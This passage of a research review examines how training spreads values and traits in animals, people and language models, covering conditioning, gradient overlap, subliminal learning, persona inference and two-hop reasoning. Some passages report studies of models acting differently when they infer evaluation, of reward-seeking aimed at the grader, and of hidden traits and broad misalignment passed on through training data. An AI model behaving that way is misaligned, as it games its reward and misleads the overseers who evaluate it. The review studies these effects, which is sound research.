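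Value transfer is thus real but does not explain transitive choice by itself. It also fails to explain what happens when an experimenter closes the series into a loop by training E over A. All five items should then have equal value, which would make the pairs impossible to learn, yet pigeons, rats and chimpanzees learn them above chance. But they stop showing transitive choice on new pairs. To explain this, later models assume that an animal remembers which item to choose in a particular pair as well as the value of each item.

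### Transitive choice in artificial networks

An ordered mental line might seem to require special machinery. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, proved that it does not, at least for a broad class of simple learning models. The simplest case is a network that processes the two items separately and adds the results. Its preference for one item over another is then a difference between two ranks, r. If training on neighbouring pairs makes each difference equal to 1, the preference for B over D follows by addition:

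r(B) − r(D) = [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(D)] = 1 + 1 = 2

The network is never given the fact that the relation is transitive, and it does not use C when it compares B with D. The larger total also matches the finding that animals do better when items are further apart.

Most networks also respond partly to the specific combination of items. Lippl and colleagues measure this tendency with a conjunctivity factor. At 0, the network uses only the items' ranks. At 1, it treats every pair as unrelated to every other, so it can memorise the training pairs but chooses between B and D at chance. Between these extremes, networks with fixed internal representations still choose transitively because common training methods favour solutions with small weights. Networks that substantially reshaped their internal representations during training did poorly on this task, although such reshaping helps on many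 others.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, tested the theory on four small language models from the Llama and Qwen families, because such models learn their own representations and the theory might not have applied to them. They fine-tuned the models on questions about which of two sports teams, some real and some invented, would probably win. The training questions compared only teams next to each other in the ranking, but the models also answered correctly about teams further apart. In a version with poker hands, the models generalized better when the ranking agreed with the real odds than when it reversed them.

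Cheng and Lippl then added an exception to a ranking of nine teams by having the sixth beat the fourth, which created a loop of the fourth, fifth and sixth. Their theory predicts that a learner will compromise between keeping a consistent ranking and memorising the exception. The learned ranks inside the loop tend to run in reverse, which lowers the teams just above the loop and raises those just below. The third team should still beat the seventh, and neither is in the loop, but the theory predicts that this is the comparison a learner is most likely to get wrong. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned only a model's final layer and penalised changes to it more and more strongly, the model eventually got this comparison consistently wrong.

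That is a clear case of one learned preference altering another that was not in the training, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the accounts of spread. The third and seventh teams change places because the ranks must jointly fit all the training pairs, not because the model links either team with something good or bad. Transitive choice alone is therefore poor evidence for a chain. Preference training on language models also uses pairs, so it could also alter preferences that it doesn't directly train.

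How a model learns relations also affects how transitive its choices are. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and Chan (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and compared relations learned in the weights with relations that appeared only in the prompt. Models that learned the relations in their weights arranged the items along a line and made more transitive choices. Models working from the prompt improved when told to imagine the items on a line.

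### Links that work in both directions

A ranking has a direction by definition, but an association may also work backwards. The psychologist Murray Sidman used matching tasks to test separately for this and two related properties. A person learns to pick B when shown A, and C when shown B. Picking A when shown B is called symmetry. Picking C when shown A is called transitivity, which here means joining two links, not ranking the items. Matching each item to itself is called reflexivity. If the person passes all three tests, the items form an equivalence class, and the person treats them as interchangeable.

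People with language usually pass these tests. *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, a study of monkeys, notes that many attempts with animals have failed, and that symmetry is a particular obstacle. The procedure may be one reason. A pigeon sees A first, in the middle of the display, and then sees B to one side as a possible answer. When the experimenter swaps their roles, the pigeon may not recognise either one as the item it learned about. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025) describes how Frank and Wasserman also trained pigeons to match each picture to itself, so that the birds saw every picture in both roles. The birds were then more likely to pass. A failure on symmetry may therefore reflect how an animal perceives the task as well as what it has associated.

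Pigeons can also connect two cues that were paired with the same choice. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) describes birds that learned to choose a large circle after either a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle after either a green light or a horizontal line. The birds next learned to choose blue after red and white after green. When they later saw the vertical line, they tended to choose blue, although nobody had trained them to. What they had learned about the red light transferred to the line, which does not look like the light and had never appeared with it.

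Mediated learning requires B to bring A to mind, so a learner whose links work only from A to B would have to rely on a chain at test. Language models often fail to reverse facts they have learned, so the order in which the training text names the festival and its sponsor could affect whether Veldan's value changes.

### How liking spreads between faces

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like a neutral thing more after seeing it with something pleasant, and less after seeing it with something unpleasant. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation.

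Walther (2002), in *Guilty by Mere Association*, asked whether a change in liking would spread one step further. Suppose Mary sees two strangers, Peter and Paul, together at a conference. Later she sees Paul talking with someone she dislikes. Walther predicted that Mary would then like both Paul and Peter less, and called the spread to Peter the spreading attitude effect. The events follow the same order as in sensory preconditioning, with Paul as the bridge item.

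In the first experiment, 40 students rated photographs of 90 men's faces on a scale from −100 to 100. For each student, a computer chose faces the student had rated as neutral and showed one (Peter) followed by another (Paul) five times. It then showed Paul followed by a face the student strongly liked, also five times. A comparison pair went through the same steps, but its second face was followed by another neutral one. Because the computer paired the faces at random, resemblance between them could not explain a consistent effect.

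When the students rated the faces again, Peter's rating had risen relative to that of the matching comparison face, but the evidence was weak, with p at about 0.06 even on a one-sided test. A second experiment with 20 students and disliked faces gave a similar result in the opposite direction. The main evidence is the average effect Walther calculated across all five experiments, which was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.63. That average includes an experiment on second-order conditioning, and some of its ten comparisons came from the same students, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. An indirect effect nearly as strong as the usual direct one would also be surprising, given how much weaker it was in rats.

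In the third experiment, Walther showed some students the first face of each pair alone five times after training. Peter kept his advantage, but Paul also kept most of his, because evaluative conditioning often survives this treatment. The experiment therefore can't serve as a revaluation test, which would show whether liking for Peter still depended on liking for Paul.

Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) used money and choices instead of faces and ratings. *Temporal structure in associative retrieval* (2015) describes a slightly modified version of what appears to be their task. Participants watched a stream of pictures in which each photograph of a face, body or scene always came before the same abstract pattern. Some of the patterns then earned money. Finally, participants chose between pictures. In the 2012 experiment, people tended to prefer photographs whose paired patterns had earned money,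 although the photographs themselves never had. The preference was stronger in people whose brains showed signs of recalling the photographs while the patterns were earning money. This resembles mediated learning in rats.

### Whether people work out the links consciously

Walther gave students an open-ended questionnaire after each experiment, and hardly any could describe the pairings or the hypothesis. In the second-order experiment, three students had guessed the purpose, and the effects generally grew stronger without them. Participants in both versions of the money task were also unaware of the pairings when questioned afterwards. These findings make it less likely that participants noticed the pairings and drew a conclusion, such as that people who keep bad company are probably bad themselves, or that they guessed what the experimenter hoped to find.

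Walther's fifth experiment tested the objection more directly. Some of the students had to keep an eight-digit number in mind throughout, which should make deliberate reasoning harder and so weaken the spreading effect if it depends on conscious inference. Instead, the effect was larger in this group (0.81 for liked faces and 0.56 for disliked ones) than among students with no number to remember (0.31 and 0.23). However, only 50 students remained in the analysis, and the difference between the groups was only moderately reliable (p = 0.04).

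Questionnaires can underestimate awareness, because a person may remember which faces were paired when looking at one of them, yet not mention this when asked a general question some minutes later. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects in people who were aware of the pairings than in people who were not, which suggests that awareness at least helps. But awareness could also be a by-product of attention, since someone who pays more attention will both remember more and learn more. In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, Stahl, Bena and colleagues (2023) developed a task to test whether liking changes when people feel they do not remember the pairing. Whether these effects require awareness was evidently still an open question two decades after Walther's experiments.

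Another version of the objection is that people treat a pairing as a hint that two things are alike. Hughes, Mattavelli and De Houwer (2018) reasoned in *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* that the hint should then be stronger when the two pictures are close together and weaker when they are far apart. In five preregistered studies with 747 participants, pairings reliably changed liking. Absolute distance made a difference, but distance relative to the other pairs did not, so the results gave this view little support.

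Even if people reason consciously, their conclusion about Peter still depends on his link to Paul and on Paul's value. The objection applies to the idea that liking spreads automatically, but not to the idea that it spreads along a chain.

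## Mathematical accounts of how value spreads

Temporal-difference learning, a rule for learning from reward, makes the chain account precise. Gradient overlap does the same for the overlap account, and Bayes' rule does so for the persona account. A formula from evolutionary biology covers a further possibility, that reinforcement learning could make a trait more common simply because the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. Each formula has an implication that the others lack, so experiments can in principle distinguish them.

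### Stored value

Much of the mathematical work on conditioning starts from a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Todd and Holmes give it as:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in a signal's value on one trial. α and β are learning rates for the signal and the outcome, λ is the most value the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined value of all the signals present. Todd and Holmes illustrate the rule with α × β = 0.3 and λ = 100. With those settings, a light that comes with food gains 30 on the first trial and 21 on the second, and reaches about 97 after ten. If a tone then joins the light, the two have only about 3 points left to share, so the tone gains less than 2, which is how the rule explains blocking.

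The rule cannot explain second-order conditioning because it allows only food itself to give a signal positive value. Suppose a new signal, A, accompanies the trained light and no food arrives. λ is now 0 and the combined value is 97, so A loses 29 points on the first trial. Under the rule, A should immediately become a sign that no food is coming, but animals usually respond to it as a good sign at first.

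Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, removes this restriction by letting the value of the next signal count as part of the outcome:

V(A) ← V(A) + α[r + γV(B) − V(A)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value of A. α is a single learning rate, r is any reward that arrives between A and B, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts what comes later. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what A led to and what the learner expected.

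Suppose earlier training has given B a value of 1, and the experimenter now presents A followed by B, with no food. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values of both A and B change. B loses half its value on each trial because nothing follows it.

| Trial | Prediction error at A | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
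| 3 | −0.225 | 0.34 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.063 |

A gains value, holds it briefly and then loses it, much as the animals' response to A appeared and then faded. But the rule never takes A below zero here, so it does not explain why long training can give A a negative value. Explaining that requires A and B to share an error term, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The temporal-difference rule also fits the usual result of the revaluation test after second-order conditioning. The learner stores V(A) separately from V(B) and changes it only when A occurs. If the experimenter stops after the first trial and presents B alone until V(B) reaches zero, V(A) stays at 0.45.

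The same feature makes sensory preconditioning impossible. When A and B come together before B has any value, every term in the bracket is zero, so V(A) stays at zero:

V(A) ← 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0

Food then raises V(B), but A's value does not change because A is absent during those trials. The rule gives A no value at the test.

Peter Dayan's successor representation, from 1993, repairs this by storing expectations separately from rewards. For each pair of signals, the learner keeps a number M(A,B), which is how much of B it expects after A, discounted for delay. It also keeps a number w(B), which is how rewarding B is. The value of A is then the sum, over everything A leads to, of expectation times reward:

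V(A) = M(A,B) × w(B) + the same product for every other signal

The learner updates M with the temporal-difference rule, with B in place of reward. With the same settings as before, M(A,B) rises to 0.45, 0.675 and 0.79 over three pairings, although neither signal has value yet. If food later gives B a reward of 1, V(A) becomes 0.79 without further experience of A. If B then loses its reward, V(A) returns to zero, as usually happens after sensory preconditioning.

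This works only if the learner credits the food to B. If the food counts as a separate event after B, M(A, food) is still zero, because A has not occurred since the food was introduced. The learner would then have to join the two links at the test, or recall A when food follows B, as rats seem to do in mediated learning.

A language model does not store a table of V or M, so these rules apply to it only by analogy, but they still suggest different outcomes for Veldan, the invented firm that sponsors a festival. If the model learns about the sponsorship first and learns to disparage the festival afterwards, stored values alone predict no change in its view of the firm, while the successor representation predicts a fall. If the order is reversed, the temporal-difference rule predicts that the model's rating of Veldan will fall and then recover as the developers add more neutral news about the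 sponsorship. None of the other accounts in this section requires that pattern.

Shard theory is a similar but looser, verbal account of values. It holds that reward strengthens the desires that led to it in a particular context, and that later values build on these earlier ones. Quintin Pope, one of its main proponents, told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that humans learn mostly from reward signals and by reducing prediction errors. Pope expects AI systems to acquire values in a broadly similar way, and does not think that a model's goal is whatever its training optimised. For example, training reduced GPT-4's errors in predicting text, but in Pope's view reducing those errors is not GPT-4's goal.

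Pope locates human values both in which plans come to mind and in which of those plans people prefer. A person asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, and probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. If early rewards shape which plans a learner considers, they also shape which later rewards it can receive, so one value could lead to another without any direct link between the things valued. Shard theory has no formula for the strength of this effect, so it is hard to test against the other accounts.

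### Gradient overlap

A gradient lists, for every weight in a model, how much a given output would change if that weight increased slightly. To raise the model's output on an example x, training moves the weights along the gradient for x. Those weights also affect other outputs. The resulting change on a different input, y, is approximately:

change on y ≈ step size × g(x) · g(y)

Here g(x) and g(y) are the two gradients, and the dot is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the inner product is zero, training on x doesn't change y. If the gradients point in similar directions, y moves the same way as x, and if they point in opposite directions, y moves the opposite way.

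In the simplest possible model, the output is a weighted sum of an input's features, and the gradient is just the list of features. Let the three features stand for festivals, firms and the details of one particular festival:

- x = (1, 0, 1), a question about the festival Veldan sponsors
- y = (1, 1, 0), a question about firms that sponsor festivals
- z = (0, 1, 0), a question about Veldan alone

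To raise the output on x by 1, training adds 0.5 to the first and third weights. This raises the output on y by 0.5, because y shares the first feature with x. The output on z does not change, although z overlaps with y. Value therefore does not spread from x to z merely because both overlap with y.

An extra training step could extend the effect to z. If the developers trained the model on its new, more favourable answers about sponsors until y rose by a further 0.5, z would rise by 0.25. Learning about the sponsorship might also change the features. If the news items gave the question about Veldan a value of 0.5 on the festival feature, so that z = (0.5, 1, 0), training on the festival alone would raise z by 0.25. Real language models can change their features in this way.

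Gradient overlap, unlike the other accounts, is symmetrical. The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so a training step on the festival should change the sponsors' learned value as much as an equal step on the sponsors changes the festival's. The temporal-difference rule, by contrast, passes value only from a signal to the one before it.

The formula describes one small step. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a related result about a whole run of fine-tuning. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some set of inputs that the developers did not mean to alter. Leaving out a scaling factor, their bound is:

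spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

In this formula, r is the size of the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, and c is a constant. σ measures the most that a weight movement of a given size can change the outputs on those examples. γ measures the overlap between the fine-tuning examples and the other inputs, and is not a discount factor here. Of all the directions in which the fine-tuning gradients can push the weights, γ comes from the one where a movement of a given size changes the other outputs least.

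The bound holds because the weights must move a distance of at least r/σ to correct errors of size r. In the setting the theorem covers, they move almost entirely in directions that the fine-tuning gradients span. Movement in any of those directions changes the other outputs by at least γ per unit of distance, so some spillover is unavoidable.

In the toy model, raising x by 1 changes y by 0.5 and the original z by 0, so the average squared change over the two is 0.125. The formula gives the same number, with γ² = 0.25, r = 1 and σ² = 2, but it doesn't show that all of the change falls on y. A developer who knew only the bound could be sure that something would change, but not whether Veldan would.

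Awasthi and colleagues show that keeping a model's weights close to where they began, as a small learning rate or early stopping aims to do, is not enough to prevent spillover. Fitting new examples requires some change to the weights, and the direction of that change determines what else the model alters. In their experiments, the overlap between gradients predicted spillover, but the distance between inputs did not. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that harmful answers cluster near the training questions, because that study measured distance between a model's activations rather than between its inputs.

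The theorem plausibly explains why spillover occurs when a language model is fine-tuned on thousands of conversations, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how much to expect. It assumes few fine-tuning examples, squared-error loss, and gradients that hardly change during training. The guarantee also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect, and more examples mean more directions. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear and simple non-linear models.

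### Many weak traces

The gradients from two texts can overlap even when a reader sees no connection between them. In a typical demonstration of subliminal learning, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers the teacher generates. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" much more often than before, although the training data never mentioned an animal.

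Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this with a simplified model of how instructions affect probabilities. They assume that the logarithm of a response's probability is close to an inner product of two lists of numbers:

log P(response | prompt, instruction) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(prompt, response)

The list φ represents the model's standing instruction, and ψ represents the prompt together with the response. The full table of the probabilities a language model produces is astronomically large, but lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of its structure, so very different texts have to share the same dimensions.

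The owl direction is the difference between φ for "you love owls" and φ for no instruction. A list of numbers from the teacher is usually slightly more probable with the owl instruction than without it, so its ψ points slightly in the owl direction. Shetty and colleagues assume that fine-tuning leaves ψ almost unchanged and mainly moves the model's default φ towards the sum of the ψ lists in the training data. Under this assumption, the student behaves roughly as if someone had given it the owl instruction.

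Weak traces can matter because they accumulate faster than random variation. Suppose each example contributes 0.05 in the owl direction, along with a random amount of typical size 1. Reading the examples one at a time would reveal almost nothing. After 100 examples, the shared part adds up to 5 and the random part typically to about 10, so the trace is still hard to detect. After 10,000 examples, the shared part is 500 and the random part is typically only about 100.

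The same reasoning applies to preference training. Shetty and colleagues calculate how much an instruction such as "you love owls" would increase the model's preference for the better response in each pair. Their theory predicts that training on the pairs with the highest scores will move a model towards the instructed behaviour, even after someone removes every pair that mentions that behaviour. An ordinary dataset could therefore change a value that the dataset's creators never considered.

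This process has no bridge item. The student doesn't have to associate owls with numbers, and questions about numbers don't have to resemble questions about animals in any way a person would notice. So a change in a model's evaluation of Veldan would not by itself show that the model had linked the firm to the festival. If the disparaging examples came from a model already biased against Veldan, training on them might pass on that bias directly. A careful experimenter would have a neutral model or a person write the examples.

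*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) examines how long such a trait lasts when each student teaches the next. In three lineages that began with a model trained on text about owls, the trait appeared in 100 of 180 responses (56%) after one generation of training on numbers and in 38 of 180 (21%) after ten. None of 300 responses from the original model showed it. On average, each of the nine generations after the first kept about 90% of the previous one's rate, though more of the loss came early.

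The trait faded less in the models' measured activations than in their behaviour. At the tenth generation, the activation measurement was still between 47% and 58% of the teacher's level, depending on the layer. A trait can thus persist inside a model that rarely shows it. But this slow decay is little evidence of how quickly value weakens along a chain of associations, because each model passed on the same trait and no value had to spread from one object to another.

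### Inference about a persona

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose a model could be playing either a malicious persona or a well-meaning one, and the malicious one starts with a probability of 0.02. The malicious persona gives bad medical advice half the time, and the well-meaning one does so by mistake 1% of the time. One bad answer in the training data is then 50 times as likely to come from the malicious persona as from the well-meaning one, so it multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 50, from 0.02/0.98 to about 1.02. This raises its probability to just over 50%, and a second bad answer raises it to about 98%.

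The change affects every subject on which the two personas differ. If the malicious persona also gives bad financial advice half the time and the well-meaning one does so 1% of the time, the chance of bad financial advice rises from about 2% to 49%. This happens even if medicine and finance are not linked or similar.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a theory of this kind, stated in words rather than numbers. It holds that post-training refines a persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves. Training examples act as evidence about who the Assistant is, strengthening some hypotheses and weakening others. For example, bad medical answers could suggest that the Assistant is malicious or being sarcastic.

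The evidence can concern more than moral character. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that said the United States had 38 states after researchers trained it to use archaic bird names. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century and would give the number of states at that time. A chain of associations from birds to American history seems a less natural explanation, though the model's representation of old-fashioned writing could also produce the change through overlap.

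Statements about the Assistant count as evidence too. In an experiment Marks and colleagues cite, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

The formula's most distinctive prediction is that the odds barely move when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because the two likelihoods become almost equal. This fits the absence of broad misalignment after such training. Researchers call rewording prompts in this way inoculation prompting. The overlap account can explain the same result only if the new wording also changes the gradients substantially.

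The arithmetic depends heavily on which personas the list includes. Suppose it also includes a persona that is generally well-meaning but unreliable about medicine, with a prior of only 0.001 and a 90% chance of giving a bad medical answer. After two bad answers, broad malice is still much more probable, at about 85%. But each further bad answer multiplies the narrower persona's odds against broad malice by 1.8, and after six the narrower persona is more probable. The same training data could therefore produce broad harm or a narrow fault, depending on assumptions that nobody can check directly. Unless researchers fix the personas and their probabilities before an experiment, the account can fit almost any result.

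It is also unclear how closely fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule, which gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. The result of training often depends on the order. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is. They leave open whether the underlying network has aims of its own and acts out the Assistant only to pursue them, or, at the other extreme, is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. If the network did have separate aims, knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict which values change.

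### Selection during reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, anything else those answers have in common becomes more likely too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the size of this side effect follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

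T is the average level of a trait across the model's answers, and s is a single answer's score on that trait. ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. The second term is the average change in an answer's score. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for a trait measured inside the model, because training can change how the model represents that trait.

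Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, and a training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as probable and each wrong answer 0.8 times as probable.

| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, agrees | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

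The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 0.40 to 0.44, which matches the 0.04 given by the covariance, even though the grader did not score agreement. The share would have stayed at 0.40 if agreement had been equally common among correct and wrong answers.

On this account, how a value spreads depends on what the model already does. If a trait never appears in the model's answers, the grader cannot select it, so the trait cannot increase in this way. The direction of the change can also reverse under the same reward if a different set of questions makes the trait more common among wrong answers. On the chain account, by contrast, Veldan's value can change even if the model never mentions the firm during training.

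Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated, positively or negatively, with answer quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a suggestion from the user, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Every few steps, the researchers measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers on 512 separate questions. In runs where at least half the training suggestions were right, the model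 eventually followed almost every wrong one. Estimates from the Price equation closely tracked this change.

The equation is true by definition once one knows ω, so its agreement with the measurements is less impressive than it sounds. It shows how much a trait changes when answers gain or lose probability, but not why a particular answer did so. The reason may be gradient overlap, for example when training on one question makes certain answers to another more likely. In the arithmetic experiment, unlike in the simulation, following the suggestion helped the model earn reward, because a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. Following it was therefore closer to a shortcut than to a trait that merely accompanied success.

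Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework concerned mainly with shortcuts. It separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and provides it.

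A simple calculation, separate from Apollo Research's mathematics, illustrates why variety could matter. Suppose a model can solve each type of task equally well with a trick specific to that type or with one general strategy. Each success makes the strategy 1% more likely relative to strategies that received no training. The general strategy starts out one-thousandth as likely as any specific trick. For simplicity, assume both receive credit at every step on a task where they apply.

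With 1,000 training steps on one type of task, the trick and the general strategy grow by the same factor, so the general strategy stays a thousand times less likely. If the developers divide the same 1,000 steps among ten types, each trick gains from only 100 of them, but the general strategy gains from all 1,000. Each trick then grows by a factor of 2.7 and the general strategy by a factor of about 21,000, which makes it nearly eight times as likely as any trick. This advantage would disappear if the model learned a separate version of the general strategy for each type of task.

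*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a different toy model. In that model, greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking, so even a rare strategy can come to dominate. Neither result requires the model to associate one kind of task with another. A value could spread from coding to medical advice because the same strategy had earned reward in both.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that descriptions of language models should match how training works. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, often only in certain contexts. Selection can increase or reduce that influence. Cognitive patterns resemble the context-dependent desires in shard theory. They also help explain how a preference might appear in one setting but not another, a difference that a single score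 for the trait would hide.

Evidence on reward-seeking in real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach several versions of OpenAI's o3 model what its grader preferred and what other parties, such as users, preferred instead. Versions from later in reinforcement learning followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the Olmo result does not refute the prediction about the variety of training environments. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on different numbers of environments.

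## Experiments on whether language models join separately learned facts

The question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Lennon is the bridge item. A question about whether to trust Veldan has the same structure if the answer depends on the festival that Veldan sponsors. Most two-hop experiments use neutral facts, which are easier to score than values. These experiments are still relevant to the chain account, because a model that can't join two neutral links when it answers a question probably can't pass a value across two links when it answers either.

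A model can make the task easier by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Once it has written "John Lennon", it can read the name and needs to recall only one more fact. Researchers therefore often require an immediate answer. This is also a stricter test for values, which could influence a model's replies without the model writing down the connection.

Even a correct immediate answer doesn't prove that the model joined the facts. Many texts mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so the model may have linked them directly, without using the facts about Lennon.

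### Teaching models invented facts

To rule out such shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 triplets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models the task. For the other 243, the models were trained only on the two separate facts and then tested on the two-hop question.

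The models recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. In the two models that allowed a finer check, the correct city was about as probable as a city picked at random from the other test answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways to get the model to combine the facts. A transformer processes text through its layers in order, so it can't use the second fact if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first. If facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones to guarantee the right order, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge item in an intermediate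 layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Models joined the two facts at least some of the time when both appeared in the same prompt, even among ten unrelated triplets. They also joined them when both had appeared in the same training document. However, a model trained on a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also learns to expect Showing after Russ, so it may not need Hay. Similarly, if a single news story named Veldan, the festival and a scandal at the festival, Veldan's reputation could suffer because the model linked Veldan directly to the scandal.

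The clearest success came when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, which require both. If it had joined every pair of facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 65%, so it joined perhaps a third of those pairs.

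Veldan is a hard case for small models because they learn both the sponsorship and the festival's reputation during fine-tuning. They should be more likely to connect the two facts if Veldan sponsors something they learned about before fine-tuning.

### Why the second step fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure inside a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 single facts, built from symbols for 2,000 items and 200 relations, and on 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions, so the model learned those facts singly but never practised using them as a step. This gave four kinds of test question. The last column shows a modified design, explained below.

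| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reaches 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Stays near chance | 84% |

To find out where the standard model went wrong, the researchers used the logit lens, which decodes the activations at each layer as if they were the final output. By the fifth layer, the bridge item was a likely output at the position of the first relation in the question. The final answer became likely only in later layers.

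Another experiment replaced the activations for the bridge item with activations for the same item taken from a different fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. As training continued, it did so less and less often, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. The model had apparently learned to represent an item in much the same way whichever fact led to it.

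The lower layers therefore find the bridge item, and the failure occurs in the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up Hay's birthplace. In a two-hop question, the model identifies Hay around the fifth layer, when only the upper layers remain. Training on two-hop questions teaches the upper layers only the facts used as second steps in those questions.

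Two further results support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the final activations almost perfectly from those at the fifth layer, which suggests that the upper layers do little further processing. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. In addition, training the upper layers directly on the unpractised facts, in the form of internal activations, enabled the model to answer many of the questions it had previously failed.

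A looped transformer avoids the problem by passing its activations through the same layers twice, so the second pass can use facts stored in the lower layers. This method also worked on real facts in ordinary language, where a looped model answered 79% of the questions that joined a practised first fact to an unpractised second one.

If larger models work similarly, the name "Veldan" might activate a model's representation of the festival but not of its bad reputation, because the model learned that reputation only from texts that named the festival. The mechanism might also explain why a fact from pretraining helps. Ordinary text often refers to well-known things indirectly, which could train a model to use facts about them as second steps. Neither study tested this.

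### Training closer to that of real models

Many controlled experiments score only the model's final answer during training, which is not how real language models are trained. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) instead trained models to predict every word in short artificial sentences. The sentences described two separate worlds of 500 items each. The models were taught all the single facts about both worlds but saw two-hop examples from only one. A standard transformer, an ordinary looped transformer and an earlier design meant for this task each correctly answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other world.

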